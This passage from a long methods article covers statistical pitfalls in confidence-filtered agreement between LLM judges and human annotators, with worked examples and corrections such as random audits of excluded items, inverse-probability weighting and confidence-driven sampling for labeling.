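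A judge that favors some systems is a bigger problem, because the bias may barely affect the correlation across all items. *M-GATE* tested whether its judges preferred models from their own developer. Averaged over the three judges, the preference was about 0.025 points, much less than the gaps between most of the models, and most of it came from Google's judge.

Rank correlation is suitable for comparing systems if the test items cover the range in which the systems differ. *M-GATE* initially found that four strong models had average scores between 4.33 and 4.51. A high correlation on items scored only 1 or 5 would be weak evidence that a judge could rank those four. The researchers therefore base their headline results on the 50 hardest sentences, where the same models average between 3.96 and 4.22, a range that is still narrow but about 40% wider.

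A system that blocks unsafe answers needs a judge that puts each answer on the correct side of a threshold. Suppose that in the first worked example a rating of 1 means "unsafe" and the system blocks only answers that the judge rates 1. The judge misses 18 of the 30 answers that the person considers unsafe. The weighted kappa on the confident answers is still 0.90 because each miss is off by only one point.

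A high exact-match rate can hide the same kind of failure when unsafe answers are rare. Suppose the 50 retained answers in the second example were labeled "safe" instead of 5 and "unsafe" instead of 4. The judge and the person still agree on 88% of the answers, but the judge misses all three that the person considers unsafe and flags three safe ones. The kappa of −0.06 is a useful warning here, but it would matter much less if the labels were "excellent" and "very good".

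Neither exact match nor kappa separates missed unsafe answers from false alarms, which usually have different consequences. An evaluator should count each kind of error directly at the threshold the system will use. The sample also needs enough unsafe answers, since catching two out of three is little evidence of how often a judge catches them.

Other uses depend on the score itself, such as comparing a system's average with a fixed target. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured this kind of agreement with a version of the intraclass correlation coefficient because, unlike ordinary correlation, it falls when one rater scores consistently higher than another. Twelve graduate students and six language models rated 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The students' and models' average scores agreed best on the 0 to 5 scale and worst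 on the 0 to 10 scale. Each group's average was highly reliable on all three scales, so reliability within each group did not guarantee agreement between them.

The average gap in points is a useful check alongside any of these measures because it does not automatically change with the spread of the scores. In the first worked example, filtering lowers it only from 0.68 to 0.60, a much smaller change than the jump in weighted kappa might suggest.

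### Moving the cut-points

A judge that orders items correctly but uses the categories differently may need only new cut-points, the scores at which one category ends and the next begins. For the 60 confident answers in the first worked example, an evaluator could count the judge's 2s as 1s and its 4s as 5s. Every rating would then match the person's, so exact match, both kappas and the rank correlation would reach their maximum. This works because the judge had already separated the good answers from the bad ones.

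The same change gives a less tidy result on all 100 answers.

| All 100 answers | Original ratings | New cut-points for every answer | New cut-points for confident answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 48% | 84% | 84% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.37 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Quadratic-weighted kappa | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.88 |

Exact match rises sharply when the new cut-points apply to every answer, but weighted kappa falls slightly. On 16 of the unsure answers, the judge and the person were already two points apart, and the new cut-points widen the gap to three. Applying the new cut-points only to confident answers avoids this, though those 16 answers stay two points apart.

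For the safety threshold, the equivalent change is to block answers the judge rates 1 or 2. This catches all 30 answers the person rated 1. It also blocks eight unsure answers the person rated 4, so about one in five blocked answers is a false alarm. An evaluator who set the threshold using only the confident answers would have seen no false alarms.

New cut-points can shift, stretch or merge a judge's categories, but they cannot reorder its ratings. They would fix a judge that is always one point too strict, but not one that swaps 4s and 5s. They also cannot separate answers that people rate 3 from answers that people rate 4 if the judge gives both a 3. In the second worked example, merging 4 and 5 would make all 50 retained ratings match, but it would remove the distinction the evaluator was trying to test.

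A single correction also works only if the judge's scores differ from people's by a consistent amount. In the study of business advice, the judge's average was 1.46 points below the managers' for keeping to constraints but only 0.51 below for actionability. Adding one point to every score would leave the constraint scores too low and make the actionability scores too high. In *M-GATE*, the judges scored an average of 0.29 points lower than the linguists for languages with the most resources, such as German and Japanese. There was no average difference for languages with the fewest resources, such as Dzongkha and Tigrinya, so a single correction of 0.21 points would make their scores too high.

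Cut-points, like confidence thresholds, may look good on a small sample by luck, so an evaluator should test them on a second set of labeled items. Ten scenarios would be far too few to set four cut-points for each quality. The labeled set should include enough items near each cut-point, where a small shift changes the category. A sample of only confident 1s and 5s gives almost no information about where the boundary between 3 and 4 should be.

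Cut-points chosen for one rating scale may also not work on another. Li and colleagues asked the same models to rate the same items on different scales, and the scores did not always convert neatly. Consistency was high for relatively objective tasks, such as judging how similar two sentences are, but much lower for rating chatbot answers and summaries. A threshold of 4 out of 5 may therefore not be equivalent to 8 out of 10.

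Replacing a judge model can also change the scores. When developers retire one of *M-GATE*'s judges, the researchers plan to check its replacement against the remaining judges and human ratings. They will then rescore the stored translations, or score a sample large enough to measure and correct the difference between the old and new panels.

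## How a result on the retained items can mislead

An evaluator can correctly calculate agreement on the retained items and still draw a false conclusion from it, usually because the conclusion depends on an assumption that filtering has made false.

### From the retained items to all items

The simplest mistake is to report agreement on the retained items as agreement on the whole task. In the opening example of 1,000 chatbot answers, the judge and the person gave the same label to 92% of the answers they were both sure about. They agreed on only 64% of the excluded answers, where at least one of them was unsure. The 92% figure would apply to all 1,000 answers only if the excluded answers resembled the retained ones.

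Medical researchers have long argued about a similar problem. A coronary CT scan, which looks for narrowed heart arteries, sometimes produces an image that doctors cannot interpret. Schuetz, Schlattmann and Dewey (2012), in *A 3-by-2 Table with an Intention-to-Diagnose Approach*, pooled 26 studies of these scans covering 2,298 patients. The test detected 98.2% of patients with the disease when they left out the uninterpretable scans, but 92.7% when they counted those scans as errors.

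*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (Pavlou, Kurtz and Song, 2021) describes a larger difference in ultrasound tests for blood clots in the leg. The test detected 70% of clots in a study that enrolled every eligible patient in turn, but 100% in some studies that chose patients less strictly. The latter studies may have left out patients who were hard to scan or whose results were ambiguous.

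Schuetz and colleagues recommend counting uninterpretable scans as errors. Ma, Suri and Chu (2014), in *A trivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic studies accounting for prevalence and non-evaluable subjects*, object that this can make a test look worse than it is. If, among patients with the disease, the uninterpretable scans were no more likely than the others to have given a wrong result, leaving them out gives an unbiased estimate of the proportion of these patients the test detects. In simulations where this held, counting uninterpretable scans as errors lowered that estimate by 12% to 21% of its true value.

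An evaluator who filters by confidence cannot assume that the discarded items are random. A laboratory that discards an accidentally contaminated urine sample loses a more or less random case, but a judge's low confidence, if it is useful at all, marks items that the judge is more likely to get wrong. The better the confidence score identifies those items, the more agreement on the retained items overstates agreement on the full set.

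Counting every excluded item as a disagreement overcorrects and understates agreement. In the opening example, it would give 46% agreement, when the true figure is 78%.

### When the filter is part of the system

One defense of reporting filtered agreement is that it is the right figure for a system that abstains by the same rule. If a judge labels only the answers where its confidence is high and people label the rest, anyone using the judge's labels needs to know how reliable those labels are, not how well the judge would have done on the other answers.

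This reply is sound when the filter uses only the judge's confidence. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* evaluates such a system, and the error rate on the accepted verdicts stayed at or below the target in every configuration tested. *The Clinical Relevance of Methods for Handling Inconclusive Medical Test Results* similarly proposes marking a range of test scores as uncertain so that doctors do not base a diagnosis on them, and reports higher accuracy for the scores outside that range.

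The system must apply the same rule to the same kind of task as the evaluation did. According to *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, confidence thresholds that work when a judge chooses between two answers become unreliable as the number of candidates grows, because higher confidence no longer consistently means less disagreement with people. An agreement rate measured on pairs may therefore not hold for a system that picks the best of ten answers.

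A joint filter rarely meets this condition. A person's confidence about an item can't be measured until they have looked at it, and by then they have usually labeled it, so the judge's label is no longer needed. Without annotators, the system can filter only on the judge's confidence. In the opening example, it would accept 700 answers instead of 500, and the judge's labels would differ from the person's on 14% of them instead of 8%.

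The same limit applied to D K and Hatzel's larger experiment, which had no annotators. The agreement figure relevant to that experiment is the 92.8% measured with GPT-5's confidence alone, not the 97.0% from the joint filter.

On some tasks, however, a person may be able to tell at a glance whether an item is clear, without labeling it. An evaluator could also train a model to predict annotators' confidence from the item itself. The system would then filter items by predicted confidence, so the evaluator would have to measure agreement on the items that this filter retains.

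A joint filter is also practical when people label everything anyway and the judge checks their work. If the judge and the person are both confident but disagree, a third person can review the item. In the opening example, this would send 40 of the 1,000 answers for review. The team could use the agreement rate to plan the workload, but not to tell whether the judge or the person is usually right.

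### Comparing models that kept different items

In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe two hypothetical models. One answers 5% of the questions and gets 99% of those right, while the other answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first is more accurate on the questions it answers, but it correctly answers only 4.95% of all the questions, compared with 72% for the second. The first may not even be better at choosing when to abstain, because the second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

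The model with the higher filtered accuracy can also be less accurate than the other model on the items it kept. Suppose two models label the same 1,000 items, and each keeps only the labels it is at least 90% confident in. Model B keeps all the items that model A keeps, and 500 more.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Items retained | 300 | 800 |
| Correct on its own retained items | 288 (96%) | 720 (90%) |
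| Correct on the 300 items both retained | 288 (96%) | 294 (98%) |
| Correct on all 1,000 items | 650 (65%) | 800 (80%) |

An evaluator who compared only the filtered accuracies would choose judge A. That comparison assumes the two retained sets are equally hard, but judge B's set includes 500 items that judge A was unsure about. Judge B got 85% of those right, which lowered its filtered accuracy. Using the same confidence threshold for both judges does not fix this, since 90% confidence may mean something quite different for one model than for another.

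Comparing the judges on the 300 shared items removes the difference in difficulty. If anything, this comparison favors judge A, whose confidence determined which items were shared. However, it doesn't measure how well each judge chooses which items to leave out. To include that ability in the comparison, an evaluator can score both judges at the same coverage, for example on the 300 items each is most confident about.

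Zhang and colleagues studied models trained to decline questions they would probably get wrong. At equal coverage, they compared one training method, TruthRL, with applying a confidence threshold to the original model. The TruthRL model had a lower error rate, which could mean it was better at answering, better at choosing what to decline, or both.

Of the questions that the TruthRL models declined, the original models had got 84.3% wrong on average. Of the questions declined by a threshold on a basic confidence score, they had got only 59.5% wrong, but this rose to 84.6% with a better score based on whether repeated answers had the same meaning. TruthRL's remaining advantage over the threshold with the better score came from giving more correct answers, so its lower error rate was not evidence that it was better at choosing when to abstain.

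### Selecting items on the outcome

If an evaluator keeps items because the judge agreed with people on them, agreement on those items will be high even if the judge is poor. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* calls this circular analysis, or "double dipping", using the same data to choose what to analyze and to draw a conclusion.

Luck alone can produce the effect. Suppose a judge and a person answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 40 papers by flipping coins. They will match about half the time. But if the evaluator keeps only the five questions with the most matches, agreement on those will be about 60%. It will fall back to about 50% when they answer the same five questions about 40 new papers.

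*The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* argues that using data twice does not always invalidate a result. It quotes a definition under which selection is circular only if the selection and the test statistic are dependent when there is no real effect. A filter on the judge's confidence is not circular by this definition if the evaluator sets the threshold in advance, because the filter would leave agreement unchanged on average if confidence were unrelated to correctness. A filter on past matches would raise agreement on the same data even if there were no real effect.

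*Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal* (van der Kuil, Messina Coimbra and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example of selecting items by agreement. Five language models applied a yes-or-no checklist to published studies that follow groups of people over time, and the number of "yes" answers measured how fully each paper reported its methods. The researchers compared each model's ranking of the papers with a ranking based on human experts' answers, first using all the questions and then using questions grouped by "prior human–LLM agreement".

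| Questions used | Rank correlation with the human ranking |
|---|---|
| All | 0.36 to 0.72 |
| High agreement | 0.58 to 0.93 |
| Medium agreement | 0.47 to 0.76 |
| Low agreement | Much lower, sometimes near zero or negative |

Van der Kuil and colleagues conclude that models often preserve the ranking when the high-agreement questions are retained. To support a claim about new papers, researchers should group the questions by agreement on one set of papers and compute the correlations on another. The study describes no separate data for the grouping, so it may have used the same answers for both steps.

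High correlations on high-agreement questions mostly follow from the arithmetic. A model that matches the experts on every question must give every paper the same score as they do, and therefore the same rank. A model that gives the opposite answer to every question would reverse the ranking. Luck is probably a smaller problem. On the original checklist, the models' average match with the experts ranged from about 10% to nearly 100% depending on the question, a far wider range than chance would produce across 38 papers.

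Van der Kuil and colleagues also suggest using the grouping to divide the work, with models answering the well-specified questions and people answering the rest. Reviewers can apply this rule to new papers, unlike a joint filter, because they know in advance which questions to give the model. Testing the rule would require choosing the questions on one set of papers, measuring agreement on another, and checking that the shorter checklist ranks papers much as the full one does.

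The researchers revised the study's checklist by rewriting ambiguous questions and removing four others. On the 38 papers used for the revision, GPT-5 mini's kappa rose from 0.52 to 0.73, but its rank correlation fell from 0.63 to 0.41. The fall could be due to chance, and the correlation rose for the other four models. Still, better agreement on individual questions does not guarantee a better ranking, so there is reason to check the ranking too.

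Selecting items by how much people disagree can make a model judge look better than people. He and colleagues examined ratings of how well short summaries described pieces of code. On the summaries where all three human raters gave different scores, the raters' alpha was about zero, while GPT-4-turbo's alpha with the median rating was between 0.41 and 0.45. This gap doesn't show that GPT-4-turbo is the better judge of difficult summaries, because selecting for disagreement among these raters guaranteed low agreement between them, and GPT-4-turbo's ratings weren't used in the selection.

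He and colleagues tested this explanation by putting a human rater in the model's place as judge. They used disagreement between two raters to select the contested summaries, then scored the third rater on them. The third rater appeared to beat the other two by 0.48 on summaries of Java code and 0.39 on Python. GPT-4-turbo's lead in the same test was smaller, at 0.26 and 0.30.

With more raters, one group can select the items and another can supply the labels. He et al. did this for programmers' notes on code changes, each of which had six raters. On the notes whose explanations the raters disagreed about most, GPT-4's agreement with the median rating was 0.24 higher than the agreement among individual raters. The gap shrank to 0.06 when they compared each rater with the median of the others, and to 0.03 when separate raters selected the notes.

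### Small retained sets and thresholds chosen afterwards

A strict filter may leave very few items. Suppose a judge matches the reference label on 28 of 30 retained items, or 93%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 78% to 99%, so the judge could be mediocre or almost perfect. With 280 matches out of 300, the interval would be 90% to 96%.

TASTE's 83% agreement for strongly confident preferences with a wide score gap came from 15 matches in 18 comparisons. The Clopper–Pearson method, which assumes that the items are independent, gives a confidence interval of 59% to 96%. The real uncertainty is greater because the comparisons share researchers and proposals, so they are not independent.

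The intervals are also valid only if the evaluator fixed the filter before seeing the results. If a judge's true agreement is 80%, it will match on at least 28 of 30 items about 4% of the time. But if an evaluator tries ten filters that each keep a different 30 items, and true agreement is 80% on all of them, the chance that at least one filter reaches 28 matches is about 36%. An evaluator who reports only that filter will appear to have found a confidence score that identifies items with higher agreement.

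Thresholds on a single score retain overlapping sets of items, which reduces this risk. But an evaluator can also choose among several confidence scores, measures of agreement and definitions of a confident annotator, and each choice adds another way to get a good result by chance. Pavlou and colleagues similarly warn that choosing a medical test's cutoff after seeing the data tends to overstate the test's accuracy, especially in small studies.

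### Groups that lose more items

A filter that raises average accuracy may not make the judge more reliable for every group of items, such as texts in different dialects or photos of men and women, because confidence may predict correctness better for some groups than for others.

In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested this assumption on five image and text datasets, chosen because they contain misleading patterns that a model could learn. One dataset consisted of chest X-rays, and the task was to detect fluid around the lungs. Doctors often treat this with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube and then miss patients who have fluid but no tube, who may not have been treated yet.

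Average accuracy rose on all five sets as the filter became stricter, but the group with the lowest accuracy often gained little. In MultiNLI, where a model decides how two sentences are logically related, lowering coverage from 100% to 50% raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20. On a set of celebrity photos, where the task was to identify hair color, accuracy for the worst group fell as coverage fell, because the models were more likely to be wrong about that group when they were more confident.

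Jones and colleagues compared each filter with a hypothetical one that kept the same numbers of correct and incorrect predictions but spread them across groups at random. The real filters did considerably worse for the group with the lowest accuracy. When the researchers trained models to have similar accuracy across groups before any filtering, stricter filters improved accuracy for every group, but this training requires knowing each training example's group.

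Filtering by confidence also excludes more items from some groups than from others. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) notes that models tend to be less certain about underrepresented groups, so abstaining when uncertain can widen existing gaps. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) points out that a group on which the model makes more errors will still have more of its items excluded, even when every group has the same maximum error rate.

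The difference in coverage between groups depends partly on the confidence score. In *The Margin Knows the Background*, Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) compared a model's raw score for its top label with the margin between its scores for the top two labels, using bird photos grouped by species and background. At 80% overall coverage, the differences in coverage between groups were 2.5 to 5.5 times larger with the margin than with the raw score, but the raw score led to more errors overall.

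A model's uncertainty can also vary with the group an annotator belongs to. Urbinati, Lai and colleagues (*Are you sure?*, 2025) compared the predictions of 11 hate-speech models with labels from annotators of known gender and ethnicity. They report that most of the models were least uncertain about labels from men and most uncertain about labels from non-white annotators, and that uncertainty did not track accuracy. An evaluator who checked only accuracy could miss these differences in uncertainty.

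In the study, the lowest uncertainty scores were mostly for white men in one dataset and for non-white men in the other. The measure compares each group with all the annotators combined, so a group that supplied most of the labels would get a low score almost automatically. The study gives evaluators a reason to check which annotators' labels a filter keeps most often, but it does not test a filter.

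Filtering on annotators' own confidence can affect the result more directly, because annotators who rarely say they are sure will supply few of the retained labels. In TASTE, one researcher supplied about 40% of the final labels.

### Treating agreement as a property of the judge

The claim that a judge "agrees with humans 92% of the time" assumes a different group of people would have given a similar figure. Narayanan tested this with two panels that had rated the same 1,600 news summaries. The table shows the correlations for each quality they rated.

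| Quality | Judge and experts | Judge and crowdworkers | Experts and crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Consistency | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

An evaluator could report that the judge correlates with human ratings fairly well or hardly at all, depending on whether the panel consists of experts or crowdworkers. From the smallest to the largest of six sizes of the same model, the judge's average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while its correlation with the crowdworkers stayed between 0.02 and 0.05. The experts' ratings predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the largest judge's did.

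Keeping the labels on which raters agree would not have been a safe way to choose between the expert and crowdworker panels. In their first round, the experts' agreement (alpha) was 0.41, below the crowdworkers' 0.49. It rose to 0.71 in a second round, when the experts could see one another's earlier scores. The crowdworkers rated only once, without seeing anyone else's scores.

Because of this difference in procedure, expertise may not be the only reason the panels diverged. Narayanan also tested only one family of models on one dataset and does not claim that the experts were right. But an evaluator who reports an agreement rate should at least say which panel it is based on.

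The choice of items can matter just as much. He and colleagues also compared Claude Opus 4.8 with the median human rating of how well programmers' notes explained code changes. Agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.60 on all 400 notes but −0.03 on the 85 that all six raters scored the same. The ratings on those 85 were heavily skewed, so the prevalence effect probably explains much of the drop.

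## How to use confidence and still account for every item

In the two-group example, the joint filter kept 522 of 1,000 items, a coverage of 52.2%, and the judge and the person agreed on 87.8% of those. Agreement on all 1,000 items also depends on the other 478, so an evaluator who uses a confidence filter needs to measure or estimate agreement on the dropped items.

### Bounds and audits

The retained set contains about 459 matches. Overall agreement would be 45.9% if the raters disagreed on every excluded item and 93.7% if they agreed on all of them. The agreement rate on the retained set is compatible with any value between these two.

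lowest possible agreement = coverage × agreement on retained items

highest possible agreement = lowest possible agreement + (1 − coverage)

This range is always as wide as the share of items the filter excludes. It is nearly 48 points here, but would be five points for a filter with 95% coverage.

Assumptions about the excluded items can narrow the range of possible overall agreement. An evaluator might assume that agreement on these items is at least 50%, the rate expected from guessing. If confidence predicts agreement, agreement on them should also be no higher than the 87.8% on the retained items. Overall agreement would then be between 69.8% and 87.8%. Either assumption can be wrong, and the first was wrong in *TASTE*, where agreement on the less confident same-prompt preferences was below 50% after discussion.

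Measuring agreement on the excluded items is better than relying on bounds. The evaluator usually has people's labels for those items already, because a joint filter depends on people's confidence. In the example, agreement on the excluded items is 61.2%, which puts overall agreement at 75.1%. The bounds are mainly useful to readers of a paper that reports only the filtered figure, or to an evaluator who filtered on the model's confidence first and had people label only the remaining items.

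That evaluator can check the excluded items by having people label a random sample of them. Suppose they label 100 of the 478 items, and their labels agree with the judge's on 61.

standard error on the excluded set = √(0.61 × 0.39 / 100) = 4.9 points

standard error on all items = 0.478 × 4.9 = 2.3 points

The estimate for all items is 75.1%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 70% to 80%. The exact standard error is slightly smaller, at 2.1 points, because the audit covers more than a fifth of the excluded items. One hundred labels narrowed the range from 48 points to about nine, and even 25 would have narrowed it to about 18.

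An audit of the excluded items has to use a random sample. If annotators choose which items to label, they may skip the most confusing ones, and the audit will have the same bias as the filter.

### Weighting items back

The evaluator now has labels for 622 items, of which 520 (83.6%) match. This percentage is too high because the retained items are overrepresented. To correct it with inverse-probability weighting, the evaluator calculates each item's chance of being labeled, gives each labeled item a weight of 1 divided by that chance, and adds up these weights instead of counting items.

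| | Items | Labeled | Chance | Weight | Matches | Weighted matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retained | 522 | 522 | 100% | 1 | 459 | 459 |
| Excluded | 478 | 100 | 20.9% | 4.78 | 61 | 292 |
| All | 1,000 | 622 | | | 520 | 751 |

Each audited item represents itself and 3.78 others like it. The weighted matches total 751 of 1,000, or 75.1%. The method requires every item to have a known, nonzero chance of selection. A filter without an audit gives the excluded items no chance of selection, so weighting cannot correct for their absence.

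Weighting also lets an evaluator concentrate review on items that are likely to contain errors. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) did this in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, using transcripts, the step-by-step records of AI agents attempting benchmark tasks. Two models scanned the transcripts for four kinds of flaw, such as an answer the agent could look up without doing the task, and graded each from 0 to 3, with 2 or 3 counting as a flag. Flaws were rare, so a random sample would have contained few of them. The researchers aimed to have people review 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each benchmark, then weighted each reviewed transcript by the size of its group divided by the number reviewed from that group.

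The weights matter most for sensitivity, the share of real flaws that the scanner flags. Suppose a scanner flags 50 of 500 transcripts. Reviewers check 25 flagged transcripts and find flaws in 20, then check 25 unflagged ones and find a flaw in one. Each reviewed transcript has a weight of 2 if flagged and 18 if unflagged, so the estimate is 40 flaws caught and 18 missed, a sensitivity of 69%. Without the weights, the estimate would be 20 of 21, or 95%.

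That estimate also depends heavily on how many flaws are found among the 25 unflagged transcripts. With none, it would have been 100%, and with two, 53%. Mohl and colleagues had the same problem with broken tools, for which they estimated GPT-5.4's sensitivity at 0.74, with a confidence interval from 0.42 to 1.00. They calculate that a usable estimate needs about 100 confirmed flaws, which at a rate of 10% would mean reviewing about 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts. Even with oversampling, they struggled to find that many flaws.

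Their results for ambiguous answer formats also show why a single agreement figure is not enough.

| Scanner | Quadratic-weighted kappa | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.97 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.89 |

Specificity is the share of sound transcripts that the scanner leaves unflagged. GPT-5.4 has the higher kappa but appears to miss three quarters of the flaws, although the intervals for sensitivity overlap. The reviewers could see the scanners' output while grading, which may have biased their grades towards it. An auditor should hide the judge's labels from the annotators where possible.

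An audit that finds no errors has limits too. If 5% of transcripts have a flaw and a reviewer spots 80% of flaws, each transcript has a 4% chance of producing a finding. The chance of finding nothing in 75 transcripts is then 0.96⁷⁵, or just under 5%, so that result rules out a flaw rate of 5% or more with about 95% confidence. For a scanner that spots only half of the flaws, Mohl and colleagues put the number of transcripts needed at about 120.

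### Using confidence to choose what people label

A random audit gives every excluded item the same chance of being checked, although the judge's confidence may be high for some and near chance for others. *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues, 2024) presents confidence-driven inference, a method that uses the whole range of confidence scores. A model labels every text, and people label a sample chosen to favor texts the model probably got wrong. The method then estimates a property of the whole collection, such as the share of news articles that lean left.

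The model first labels a text and then, in a second prompt, gives the probability that its label is right. As human labels come in, a separate predictor learns how large the model's squared error tends to be at each level of confidence. A text's chance of going to a person is proportional to the square root of its predicted squared error, scaled to fit the budget. For an average or a share, the estimate is:

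estimate = (1/n) × Σ [λĤᵢ + (Hᵢ − λĤᵢ) × ξᵢ/πᵢ]

Here Ĥᵢ is the model's label for text i, Hᵢ is the human label, and πᵢ is the probability that a person labels the text. ξᵢ is 1 if a person labeled it and 0 otherwise, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the estimate relies on the model. Since ξᵢ equals 1 with probability πᵢ, the fraction ξᵢ/πᵢ averages 1, so the two λĤᵢ terms cancel on average and leave the human label. The model's errors therefore do not bias the estimate, however bad they are. At λ = 0 the formula is ordinary inverse-probability weighting.

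Suppose a judge calls 700 of 1,000 answers acceptable. It is confident about 600 answers, where people would disagree with 7.5% of its labels, and unsure about 400, where they would disagree with 30%. The error rate is four times as high on the unsure answers, so people should label them at twice the rate. With λ = 1:

| | Answers | Labeled by people | Judge too lenient | Judge too strict | Correction |
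|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 600 | 120 (20%) | 7 | 2 | −5 / 0.20 = −25 |
| Unsure | 400 | 160 (40%) | 39 | 9 | −30 / 0.40 = −75 |

The corrected estimate is 700 − 25 − 75 = 600 acceptable answers, or 60% instead of 70%. Three quarters of the correction comes from the unsure answers, which a confidence filter would have discarded. With that filter, people would also have had no particular reason to check the confident answers.

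Gligorić and colleagues tested the method on five quantities, using labels from GPT-4o. Two concerned how wording affects the perceived politeness of 5,480 online requests. The third was an odds ratio for 2,300 headlines, comparing how often headlines with and without words such as "proven" treat global warming as a serious concern. The last two were the shares of left-leaning and right-leaning texts among 2,000 news articles. The researchers measured the gain in effective sample size, which is how many more human labels an estimate would have needed to be as accurate without the model. The table gives the gains with 500 human labels. Its last column shows how often a 90% confidence interval based only on the model's labels contained the value from the full set of human labels.

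| Quantity | Gain, confidence-driven | Gain, people label random texts | Model-only intervals that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of hedging on politeness | +30% | −17% | 52% |
| Effect of "we" and "our" on politeness | +319% | −8% | 69% |
| Odds ratio for global warming headlines | +103% | +14% | 0% |
| Share of left-leaning articles | +30% | +21% | 2% |
| Share of right-leaning articles | +64% | +61% | 90% |

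Some of the confidence-driven version's advantage over the random version in the two middle columns may come from how λ was set rather than from confidence, especially where the random version did worse than using no model. The random version fixed λ at 1, while the confidence-driven version chose the λ that minimized the error.

Higher agreement with people does not guarantee a correct conclusion. GPT-4o agreed with people better on the headlines (a kappa of 0.57) than in either of the other two settings, but its labels alone put the odds ratio on the wrong side of 1. A researcher using only those labels would have drawn the opposite conclusion about the affirming words.

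The same formula can estimate a judge's agreement with people. The evaluator sets Hᵢ to 1 if the judge's label matches the person's and 0 if it doesn't, and uses the judge's confidence as Ĥᵢ. The result is an estimated agreement rate for all items, even though people mostly label the ones where agreement is in doubt.

The method requires that the texts be a fair sample of the population of interest and that the researcher can get a human label for any text chosen. If the confidence scores are poor, using them to choose texts can give a less accurate estimate than choosing at random. Tuning λ ensures only that, for a given choice of texts, adding the model's labels does not make the estimate less accurate. The correction moves the estimate towards the human labels, so it does not remove mistakes that the people share with the model.

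### Keeping the probabilities

The model's label in this formula can be a set of probabilities instead of a single category. Wang and Li compared using the model's top category with using its probabilities for all categories. Suppose a model gives a sentence a 60% chance of being opinion, and people call 60% of such sentences opinion. The average squared gap from the human label is 0.40 if the model's label is recorded as 1, for "opinion", and 0.24 if it is recorded as 0.60. Smaller gaps mean smaller corrections, so the small human sample adds less noise.

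The study tested three models on news sentences, hate-speech comments and reports of protests, estimating how the categories varied with factors such as the outlet or region. Without human correction, using the model's probabilities gave more accurate estimates than using its top category in only five of nine cases. With correction, it did so in all nine. Using the probabilities reduced the error by 3% to 21% when the model's output went straight into the correction formula, and by 0.6% to 4% when a regression trained on the human labels refined the output first.

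For the news sentences and the protest reports, the refined version needed about 6% to 12% fewer human labels for the same accuracy at small budgets. The reduction was smaller for hate speech, and close to zero for one model. Relying too much on the model can also make estimates worse. On hate speech, the unrefined correction gave less accurate estimates with two of the three models than the same human labels gave alone. Wang and Li used that correction without the λ that is meant to prevent this.

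Storing the probabilities costs nothing extra when the model produces them anyway, and nobody can recover them later from a file of top categories.

### Scoring contested items

An evaluation that includes uncertain items needs a way to score them. If three people split two to one on an item, exact match counts a judge that agrees with the minority as entirely wrong. Filtering avoids this by dropping the item, but there are ways to keep it and still account for the uncertainty.

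One is to give the item less weight. Matton, Balaji and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying Phonotrauma Severity from Vocal Fold Images with Soft Ordinal Regression*, trained models to grade damage to the vocal folds. Three surgeons independently rated 151 of the 214 images as mild, moderate or severe, and all three agreed on only 49% of those. The researchers took the most common rating as the reference label and weighted each image by the share of raters who chose it:

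weighted score = Σ (weight × score) / Σ weight

A unanimous image has a weight of 1, and an image with a two-to-one split has a weight of 2/3. Suppose there are equal numbers of each, and a model is right on 90% of the unanimous images and 60% of the split ones. Its unweighted accuracy is 75% and its weighted accuracy is 78%. Keeping only the unanimous images would give 90%.

Matton and colleagues also report any-rater accuracy, the share of images on which the model matches at least one rater. Their most accurate model scored 0.79 on weighted accuracy and 0.89 on any-rater accuracy. Any-rater accuracy is lenient because when three surgeons give an image three different ratings, the model is very likely to match one of them.

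The weights depend on who rated which items. The researchers compare that model's quadratic-weighted kappa of 0.86 with an upper limit of 0.88 for agreement between experts. The experts' kappa was only 0.61 on the 151 images that surgeons rated separately. The researchers got 0.88 by adding 63 images and assuming perfect agreement on them. All 63 were healthy or severe, so they also widened the range of ratings, which raises this kind of kappa.

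An evaluator with several labels per item can instead compare the judge's probabilities with the whole distribution of human votes. One measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P is the people's distribution, Q is the judge's and M is the average of the two:

divergence = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Suppose three of five people call a sentence opinion and two call it factual.

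| Judge's probabilities | Exact match with the majority | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 60% opinion, 40% factual | Yes | 0.00 |
| 100% opinion | Yes | 0.24 |
| 100% factual | No | 0.40 |

Exact match does not distinguish between the first two judges. On the news sentences, Wang and Li found that the models' probabilities were about half as far from the human votes as the models' top categories were. On hate speech, the distance was 9% to 23% smaller. A low divergence from the human votes does not prove that a judge can identify which items divide people, because a judge that always answered 50–50 would also do well on evenly divided items.

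### When more than one label is acceptable

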